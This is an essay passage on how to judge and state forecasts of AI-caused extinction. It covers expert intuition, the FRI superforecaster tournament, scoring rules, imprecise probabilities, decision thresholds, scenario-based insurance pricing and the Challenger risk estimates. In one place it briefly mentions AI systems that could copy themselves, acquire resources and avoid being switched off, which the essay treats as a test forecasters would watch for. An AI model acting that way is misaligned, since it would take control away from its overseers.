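The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly and couldn't always say how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they largely agreed. A person can develop skilled intuition if the environment is regular enough to learn from and she gets long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

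Fires behave in fairly regular ways, and a fire commander sees within minutes whether he has judged one correctly. Stock pickers also get plenty of feedback, but share prices are so hard to predict that most of it is noise. Long-range political forecasters have neither regular patterns to learn from nor quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, and that professionals may be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another without noticing the difference.

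New technologies meet these conditions only in part. The price of computation and the scores of AI systems on standard tests have followed fairly regular trends, and forecasters who predict next year's scores will soon learn how accurate they were, so they could become good at it. They have had no such practice at predicting loss of control of a superintelligent AI, because it has never happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Skill in one area may also not carry over to another. An AI researcher may have excellent intuitions about training a model but poor ones about what governments and companies will do with it.

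Related research compares experts with formulas. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in medicine and psychology in which both predicted the same outcomes. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did clearly better in just under half of the studies and about equally well in most of the rest, while the experts did clearly better in only eight. Under other methods of comparison, the formulas did clearly better in a third of the studies and the experts in 16%.

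Grove's result seems to favour models over hunches, but his formulas were fitted to past cases. A researcher can use the records of past patients to build a formula that predicts relapse, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The AI 2027 simulation relies on judgement for many of its inputs, so it resembles the predictions of Grove's clinicians at least as much as those of his formulas. His result applies better to the simple extrapolation of a measured trend.

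### A tournament about the end of the world

The most thorough attempt to get good judgements about the risk of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. It involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had earned that name by accurately forecasting things like foreign elections and the price of gold, usually a year or two ahead. The experts had studied AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general.

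Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, describes the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, which were supposed to argue towards agreement. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

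The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. Participants also voted for the teammates who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

No organiser can pay someone for correctly predicting human extinction. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. The hope is that a forecaster who expects others to think carefully will do best by thinking carefully herself. In a test on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction, because evidence is so scarce that extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. They add that people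 in a future tournament could score well by guessing close to the medians FRI has now published.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts in each row specialise in that risk, except in the first and last rows, where they come from all fields. "Catastrophe" means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
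|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | almost the same |

The last row suggests that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander found the same pattern elsewhere in the results. The two groups gave similar answers about global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, where they had past data or established models to work from. They disagreed about unprecedented events, such as a global nuclear war or an AI takeover.

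### Four months of argument

The discussion brought the groups only a little closer. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger cautions against reading much into the change. Participants had influenced one another, which makes the usual test of statistical significance unreliable, and the experts may have been reacting to news about AI safety.

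Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalls an expert citing Toby Ord's book as the basis for a forecast, and a superforecaster replying that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions. He noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype.

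More time might not have helped. FRI's later collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics had 22 participants. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. According to *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting*, the sceptics had started at 0.1% and moved only that far after 80 hours. The essay attributes this small change to the lack of explicit models. Karger thought the two groups understood each other's arguments well by the end.

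Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. The pattern in the forecasts fits Kahneman and Klein's account, since they became extreme where feedback was furthest away, but it does not show that the worried participants were wrong. Someone who expects a technology to become dangerous only when it is much more powerful should also make ordinary forecasts for the near future and alarming ones for later.

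Who took part may also have affected the medians. In the discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% against 19%). Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were obviously wrong, so the sceptical group may have lost some of its strongest sceptics.

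### The first forecasts come due

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the 38 questions were about AI: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

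| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters'. But they are not independent. Language models improved faster than expected, and that probably explains most of each result. The evidence is therefore closer to a single result that the experts thought two or three times as likely as the superforecasters did. This is a reason, though not an overwhelming one, to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress.

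On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected rapid change in general, and not only because they understood AI better.

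Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. In 2024, before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone's estimates of extinction deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because earlier research had found them more accurate than experts. The tournament results don't support that ranking. Karger had told his interviewers that he expected the results to be "muddled" and that the experts might do better on AI.

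Individual forecasters from both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. This resembles Grove's finding, although the questions favoured the rules, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did no better than extending the trend, and there was only weak evidence that it beat predicting no change.

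FRI also checked whether people who had forecast the near future well held particular views about the end of the century. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the results don't help anyone who hoped to settle the argument by following the best forecasters. They are only weak evidence, though, that skill makes no difference to long-range judgement. Thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, and most participants were already good forecasters, so their skill varied little and any correlation would be hard to detect.

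### Too slow and too fast

Later evidence also suggests that most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In 2026, FRI judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was probably still underestimating it substantially.

AI 2027 erred in the opposite direction. When the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025, it found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A later assessment put the figure nearer 75%. Something predicted to take two years would take about three years and one month at 65% of the predicted pace, and two years and eight months at 75%.

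This is a respectable result for such a detailed story, especially when so many forecasters were too cautious. The forecasters marked their own work, but their predictions were definite enough for others to check. The grade supports their judgement about how quickly AI would improve in 2025. It gives much weaker support to the sharp acceleration the story describes in 2027, because someone who rejected that part entirely could have made the same predictions for 2025 by extending recent trends.

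The grade and the tournament results also measure different things, so they cannot be combined into one ranking. The tournament participants gave probabilities for particular scores, while the grade compares the speed of progress with a single story. But both are useful for correcting forecasts. A reader who knows that a forecaster has repeatedly predicted progress that was too slow or too fast can adjust the next date she predicts, provided the cause of the error hasn't changed.

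### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Even an excellent record may not reveal a serious fault in how someone judges rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with a thought experiment that compares a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability of every event, with a second who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the true chance of something is one in a million, she says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Each forecasts a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before there was a 95% chance that the perfect forecaster had the better average score.

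The two differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred. Because the Brier score squares errors, the cautious forecaster can expect to lose to the other by at most 0.01², or 0.0001, on any event. Her average loss is about a third of that on the rare events, and about 0.0000003 over all events.

Luck has a far larger effect. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the typical effect of luck on an average of *N* scores is

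√(0.1/*N*)

*N* has to be about a trillion for this to fall to 0.0000003. The logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, penalises the cautious forecaster more heavily, by about 0.000025 on average. But telling the two apart would still take more than a hundred million forecasts.

These numbers are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, and one may get an easier set. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on 99 out of every 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. On the same assumptions, roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either scoring rule, which is still hundreds of times more than the 172 in the persuasion tournament.

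A more direct test ignores average scores and looks only at the rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, her probabilities are probably too high, because there was only a 5% chance of this if they were right. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call such overestimation "empirically undetectable". But the number of events needed rises as the probability falls. Testing a forecast of one in 10,000 this way takes about 30,000 events, and there are not that many that resemble human extinction.

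They also argue that scoring rules encourage people to exaggerate small risks. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a number towards the top of her range. This incentive distorts forecasts less than it seems to. Suppose she thinks a risk is probably one in a million but sees a one in ten chance that it is really 10%. Her best report under the scoring rule is the average, about 1%. That is much higher than the figure she considers most likely, but it is also the right one for deciding how much to spend on protection.

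Separate evidence suggests that people handle tiny probabilities badly. When FRI asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less affected, because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. But even a hundredfold drop could matter, since it would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into about one in 26,000.

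Larger probabilities are much easier to check. If one forecaster correctly gives each of a series of events a 70% chance and another gives each 50%, there is a 95% chance that the first will have the better Brier score after about 60 events. If someone gives each of 30 events a 10% chance and none of them happens, that is enough to cast doubt on her forecasts. The scoring problem therefore applies to claims that the risk of extinction is one in a million, or that it is 1% rather than one in a million. It hardly affects forecasts of when AI will pass a test or claims that catastrophe is as likely as not, although there are no similar events on which to test someone who makes the latter claim.

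### From next year to the next century

The case for trusting a record on short-term questions is that forecasting skill is partly general. Superforecasters have stayed accurate over time on questions about many countries and subjects, so they must be relying on more than knowledge of one country or subject. Looking up how often similar things have happened, and changing one's mind when the evidence changes, should help with a forecast for 2040 as well as one for next year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this argument. They think someone who has predicted earlier AI milestones well is more likely to predict later ones well, as long as the milestones are clear enough for people to agree on whether AI has reached them.

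They object to going further because forecasting skill may not extend to a very different subject. If a forecaster with a superb record on elections announced, without giving evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would start preparing. Sarma and colleagues likewise warn that a person may be well calibrated about next year's test scores and badly calibrated about human-level AI. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about when AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had failed. They see no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh the views of AI researchers, who know the subject, against those of superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting.

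Questions that resolve soon may also fail to separate people who disagree about the long run. Karger points out that the start of an exponential curve is hard to distinguish from a flat line. Suppose AI does 1% of some kind of work today. One forecaster expects its share to double every year, and another expects it to rise by one percentage point a year. Both predict 2% next year. For the year after, they predict 4% and 3%, which a noisy measurement might not distinguish. After six years, they predict 64% and 7%. If the share does double every year, the second forecaster will have as good a record as the first after one year, despite being badly wrong about the sixth.

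FRI's study of the 22 people who disagreed about AI found something similar. The participants expected that even the best question that would be answered by 2030 would narrow their gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point. The sceptics would change their minds more if an independent evaluator concluded that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Their estimate would then rise from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave such a conclusion only about a 1% chance by 2030.

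Groups with good records can also disagree. A reader of FRI's announcement observed that Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus, which had both done very well in a public contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that this was a handful of cases, and that such groups may share a social circle as well as forecasting skill.

It is most reasonable to give a track record more weight the closer the new question is to the old ones. Someone who has predicted AI test scores well for several years deserves extra trust about next year's scores, and some about when AI will be able to do a software engineer's job. She deserves little extra trust about whether people would keep control of a superintelligent system, because her successes didn't depend on knowing that. A bad record can also be informative. The superforecasters' low probabilities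 for AI progress are a good reason to doubt their median date of 2060 for advanced AI, which is later than the experts' 2046.

They are a weaker reason to doubt the superforecasters' estimate of extinction. After the tournament, FRI asked them to suppose that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, and their median estimate rose from 0.38% to only 1%. Most of their disagreement with the experts must therefore have been about what would happen after it arrived. The next group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have a much better record on the speed of AI progress, but that won't settle the disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

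## Should the judgement be a single number at all?

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38% and the experts put it at 3%, and neither group's record shows which figure to trust. Some philosophers and economists think that evidence this thin supports a range of probabilities without favouring any number within it, including the midpoint that a government might choose as a compromise.

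### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she knows what could happen and how likely each outcome is. Someone faces uncertainty, now often called Knightian uncertainty, when she can list the outcomes but has no basis for giving them probabilities. John Maynard Keynes wrote about similar cases, such as the price of copper in twenty years' time and how soon a new invention would become obsolete. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) quotes his remark that about such matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

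A believer in subjective probability can easily reply to Keynes that if a probability only expresses how confident someone is, that person can always give one. Modern defenders of ranges accept that probabilities express confidence, but deny that a person's confidence should always be a single number.

Elga rejects the view that some judgements shouldn't be a single number, but gives a good example in its favour. A stranger stops you in the street and pulls three objects from a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. You could put the probability that the next object will be toothpaste at 18%, 54% or 91%, and each seems arbitrary. Lack of evidence is only part of the problem. You also know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but there 50% is clearly right, because odd and even are symmetrical. The bag offers no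 such symmetry and no useful statistics.

The philosopher James Joyce concluded in 2005 that imprecise degrees of belief are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, even someone with unlimited computing power and the same evidence about the bag would have no good reason to choose 54% over 52%.

Most people already accept that probabilities can be somewhat imprecise. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and hearing "0.50496847". The answer is silly, and Clifton infers that the only open question is how imprecise a belief should be in each case. A defender of single numbers might reply that the answer is silly only because nobody can know their own confidence to eight decimal places, but that reply does not justify choosing 5% over 30% for a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

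### What a range means

An imprecise probability is the set of numbers that the evidence doesn't rule out. Someone who holds one updates every number in the set by Bayes' rule. Suppose her range for some event is 5% to 30%, and she learns something that is twice as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Her new range is 9.5% to 46%.

A range of probabilities differs from a margin of error, because the person who holds it doesn't believe that more thought would reveal one correct number inside it. It also differs from a probability of 50%, as *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) illustrates with the question of whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Suppose the number rises to 40,000, which is slight evidence in favour. Someone who was at exactly 50% should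 now lean towards a pause, but someone whose range was 30% to 70% might move to 31% to 71% and still have no view either way.

Anyone who uses a range has to choose its limits. Some philosophers have suggested that a person with no relevant evidence should use the whole range from 0 to 100%. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, objects that this can make learning impossible. Suppose a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by ten. A starting probability of 1% rises to about 9%, but one of 0.1% rises to about 1%, so 1% is still in the range. If the range contains every starting point, it will still contain almost every answer after any amount of such evidence. To learn anything, the person has to exclude some starting points without evidence. DiGiovanni accepts that the exact limits are arbitrary, but thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number.

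### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never use a range, because no sensible rule connects ranges to decisions. Suppose someone cares only about money and knows she is about to be offered two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

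| Probability of rain | Expected gain from bet A | Expected gain from bet B | Gain from taking both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Bet A is attractive if the probability of rain is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will take at least one of them. But suppose someone has a range of probabilities, from 10% to 80%. Bet A is good at some of these probabilities and bad at others, so it seems she may refuse it. A moment later she may refuse bet B for the same reason. She has then turned down the guaranteed $5 she would have made by taking both, although she knew about both bets from the start and her opinion about the rain never changed.

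One response is to accept this. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who helped develop the theory of imprecise probability, thought that a rational person might refuse both bets. Elga finds this implausible but admits that he has no further argument against it.

Another is to bet according to the middle of the range, 45%. She would then take both bets. But she would also have to treat a ticket that pays $100 if it rains as worth exactly $45, which brings back the precision that the range was supposed to avoid.

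She could also let her choices narrow her range. If she refused bet A, her range would shrink to 60–80%, the probabilities at which refusing makes sense, and she would then accept bet B. Elga objects that this changes her opinion about the weather without any new evidence about it, as if deciding to put on a poncho made her confident of rain.

A more promising idea is for her to refuse bet A and plan to accept bet B. Elga replies that when she decides on bet B, its payoffs are the same as if nobody had offered her bet A. If she cares only about money, he sees no reason why she should be free to refuse bet B if she was never offered bet A, but not if she has refused bet A.

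The plan is easier to defend than Elga allows. If someone offered her both bets together, she could take neither, A alone, B alone, or both. Taking both is $5 better than taking neither at every probability in her range, so she could rule out taking neither without choosing a single probability. She risks rejecting both only if she decides on each bet separately and ignores what she has already done. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga has not established his conclusion. Elga can still ask why she should stick to a plan once bet A is no longer available, but a government has ordinary reasons to treat related decisions as a whole.

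Even if Elga is right, his argument is little help with a disputed estimate. He says that each rational person must have a single probability, but allows that two rational people with the same evidence might have different ones. On his view, an adviser who says 5% and another who says 30% could both be rational.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Under Knight's uncertainty, people can at least list the possible outcomes. Unawareness is a deeper kind of ignorance, in which nobody has thought of some of them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, contrast AI with new medicines. Regulators may not know how often a drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how much harm it does. With advanced AI, they may not know which harms to look for.

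Unawareness rarely matters in everyday life. As DiGiovanni points out, nobody can list everything that might go wrong when they eat a sandwich, but people understand sandwiches well and have eaten many of them. He argues that intuitions about the long-term effects of advanced AI are backed by neither understanding nor experience of this kind. People have also been wrong about whether their efforts would help. Early campaigners who warned about the dangers of advanced AI expected to reduce them, but they may have helped inspire the companies now building it.

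DiGiovanni concludes that intuitions about unprecedented events cannot determine precise values. He doesn't think superforecasters' success at predicting politics and wars shows otherwise, because those events depend on human behaviour that people know fairly well. He would treat models the same way. If a modeller has reasons for setting an input at 40 and reasons for setting it at 50, but no way to weigh them, DiGiovanni would keep the whole range from 40 to 50. He still considers some numbers unreasonable, such as a median of 2060 for the arrival of human-level AI, because he thinks AI progress has been too fast for that.

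One of the AI 2027 forecasters agreed that nobody could determine such inputs precisely, but still thought the modelling was worth doing. Even if it was, that isn't a reason to trust the model's median more than nearby numbers.

A better reply to DiGiovanni is that unawareness alone doesn't prevent people from comparing two options. Suppose a safety measure has known benefits worth 10 on some scale, and unknown effects that might be good or bad. If there is no more reason to expect bad effects than good ones, it seems natural to count them as zero on average and value the measure at 10. DiGiovanni would answer that nobody has grounds for assuming they cancel out. If their average could be anything from −30 to 30, the measure's value could be anything from −20 to 40, and nobody could say whether it was worth taking. But the −30 needs a justification too. If the average were between −5 and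 5, the measure would be worth taking despite the unknowns.

DiGiovanni supports a wide range with a list of cases in which a new consideration made a good idea look bad. These cases show that reversals happen, but to know how often, someone would also have to count the cases in which the first impression held up. Until then, the width of the range is also a matter of judgement.

Elga's argument can't settle this. Vasco Grilo shared Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026 (*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*), saying that he agreed with it and was therefore not concerned about the argument from unawareness. But requiring everyone to have a precise number doesn't make anyone's number accurate, since Grilo could meet the requirement with an estimate of −20 or of 40.

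DiGiovanni's case is strongest against claims that an action will make the distant future better overall, since those claims depend on all of the action's effects. It is weaker against a probability of human extinction by 2100, because people know which outcome they are judging, even though they may not have thought of every way it could happen.

### How far would new evidence move the number?

A forecaster can convey some of this without giving a range, by stating a single number together with its resilience, meaning how well it would hold up against new evidence. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, and both think there is a one in four chance that a major study due next year will bring bad news.

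| Adviser | Estimate now | After bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has thin evidence | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| Has extensive evidence | 10% | 10.6% | 9.8% |

Each adviser's two later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, average to her present 10%. In the first row, for example, 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%. This must be true of anyone whose probabilities are coherent, because an adviser who expected the study to raise her estimate on average should have raised it already. So she can't expect the study to raise or lower her estimate on average, but she can say how far she expects it to move.

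That affects whether to wait for the study. Suppose a government would act if the probability were above 15%. If it relies on the adviser with thin evidence, the study might change its decision, so waiting a year could be worthwhile. If it relies on the other adviser, neither result would take the estimate past 15%, so waiting would gain nothing.

If the government has to decide today, both advisers' estimates lead to the same choice, because even a fragile 10% can go into an ordinary calculation. This is the main practical advantage of resilience over a range, and also the reason DiGiovanni doesn't accept resilience as a substitute for one. Someone who has no idea how to weigh the arguments for 5% against those for 30% has no grounds for acting on 10%, however fragile she admits it to be. If she took a weighted average of the range, she would need grounds for the weights.

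Stating resilience also takes judgement, since the adviser has to guess how she would react to a study that doesn't exist yet. But she can check her guess against her reaction when the study comes out, whereas she may have to wait decades to find out anything about the 10%.

### When the choice of number matters

Many disagreements about probabilities have no effect on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs *C*, the catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, and the precaution removes a fraction *r* of the risk. For a government that wants to minimise its expected losses, the precaution is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above

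threshold = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

A $1 billion programme that would halve the risk of a $200 billion disaster is worth funding if the probability of the disaster is above a threshold of 1%. An adviser who says 5% and another who says 30% should both support it, and so should someone who will only say that the probability is between 5% and 30%. If the programme costs $10 billion, the threshold rises to 10%, and only the second adviser should support it. Both medians from the 2022 tournament are above a threshold of 0.1%, but a threshold of 1% falls between the superforecasters' median and the experts'.

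Under the rule DiGiovanni favours, someone with a range of probabilities prefers one option to another only if it is better at every probability in the range. With a range of 5% to 30% and a threshold of 10%, this rule recommends neither buying the programme nor refusing it. He thinks people can then choose on other grounds, such as a moral duty that doesn't depend on the total consequences. Someone with a single number always gets an answer, but the answer is arbitrary if she chose the number arbitrarily.

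Calculating the threshold can also show that people are arguing about the wrong number. If the $1 billion programme might remove from 5% to 50% of the risk, its threshold could be from 10% down to 1%. More research on whether the programme works might then be more useful than more research on the probability of disaster.

Agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe would not settle people's disagreements about whether some measures would reduce the risk at all. DiGiovanni notes that a pause in AI development might give safety researchers time to catch up, or might mainly restrain careful developers while reckless ones carried on. If a pause would increase the risk by a fixed proportion, it would do more harm the likelier the catastrophe was to begin with.

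### Choosing an option that works across the range

Robust decision making is a way to choose when people can't narrow the range of probabilities. The analyst looks for an option that does acceptably across the whole range, rather than the one that does best at a single probability.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, and its probability is between 5% and 30%. A government can do nothing, pay 4 for a safeguard that removes 70% of the risk, or impose a ban that costs 10 and removes all of it. The table shows the price of each option plus the expected loss that remains.

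| Option | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 30% | Most it can exceed the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| Safeguard | 5.5 | 13 | 3 |
| Ban | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Doing nothing is best at 5% and the ban is best at 30%. The safeguard isn't best at either probability, but its expected cost is never more than 3 above that of the best option. An adviser who says 5% and one who says 30% could therefore both accept the safeguard without agreeing on a probability. Choosing the option with the smallest figure in the last column is called minimax regret, which DiGiovanni mentions as one rule worth exploring.

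The method still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the range. One adviser might insist on including 60%, where the safeguard's expected cost is 22 and the ban's is 10. The safeguard's expected cost could then exceed the best option's by 12, so minimax regret would favour the ban, even though nobody had said that 60% was likely. The most extreme estimate in the range can determine the choice under this rule, so people who disagree about the probability may end up disagreeing about which estimates to include.

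Someone also has to decide what expected cost is acceptable. Over the original range, a government that can tolerate an expected cost of 15 could choose either the safeguard or the ban, while one that can tolerate only 12 would have to choose the ban.

### Pricing imaginary catastrophes

An analyst can't test options against a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues propose combining written scenarios with numerical estimates to reduce this problem. Their model is terrorism insurance, where the US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One request describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind speed.

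Carpenter and colleagues want a permanent institution to do this for AI. One team would write a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine their estimates with data on past disasters, publish the result and start again with a new story. Each round would help people prepare for a catastrophe that nobody had imagined before.

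In their model, a scenario's expected annual loss is its yearly rate multiplied by its average damage. A $50 billion catastrophe that happens once in 200 years adds $250 million a year. An analyst who doesn't use the process might still think of the scenario by herself, with probability π. On average she will leave out

(1 − π) × rate × average damage

If π is 20%, she will underestimate the annual loss by $200 million.

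This result compares her estimate with the underwriters', not with the real risk. It shows that she underestimates that risk only if the underwriters are about right, and the model assumes that their errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that when no catastrophe has occurred, "there is no reality check" on the estimates. The terrorism exercise doesn't test the hardest part either, because insurers mainly estimate their losses if the bomb goes off, not the chance that it will.

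Carpenter and colleagues do consider what would happen if the underwriters were too anxious and their estimates led a regulator to ban or delay AI needlessly. They want to keep the underwriters separate from the writers so that the underwriters can give a frightening but far-fetched story a low probability. But in working out how this would improve the estimates, they assume that the underwriters make smaller errors about the frequency of larger calamities. They don't explain how the underwriters would do this, saying only that it would probably depend on their experience, expertise and capacity. An underwriter's experience comes mostly from events that produce insurance claims, so it may not help much in judging the chance that AI will escape human control.

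The stories can be useful even if the numbers are wrong. In one, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Writing out the steps shows where somebody could intervene, for instance by watching for suspicious requests to the AI or by controlling access to laboratories. A government could adopt such measures, if they are cheap, without knowing whether the attack would happen once in a hundred years or once in ten thousand.

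Carpenter and colleagues admit that writers may favour dramatic stories or ones that resemble past disasters, but argue that even biased scenario writing improves risk estimates as long as it produces new scenarios. New scenarios may not improve the estimate, however, because overestimating each of many routes to disaster can make the total far too high. If the underwriters' total were more than twice the true risk, an analyst who thought of none of the scenarios and put the risk at zero would have been closer.

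## Is it misleading to present such judgements as rigorous, and how can they be stated fairly?

An author can mislead people by claiming more support for a forecast than there is. Readers can also wrongly assume that a number has support its author never claimed. Authors can stop overclaiming, but it is harder to stop readers from treating a number or a graph as the result of careful measurement.

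### Flying every day for 300 years

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killed all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman writes that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing the shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

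The available records implied a much higher risk than the managers' figure. The official in charge of safety at the launch range had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that even with special care 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew. They wrote that because the shuttle carried one, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

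The officials said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. But the engineers judged the risk to be a thousand times higher than the managers did. Feynman suggested that the managers either wanted to protect NASA's funding or sincerely believed their figure because they hardly talked to their engineers.

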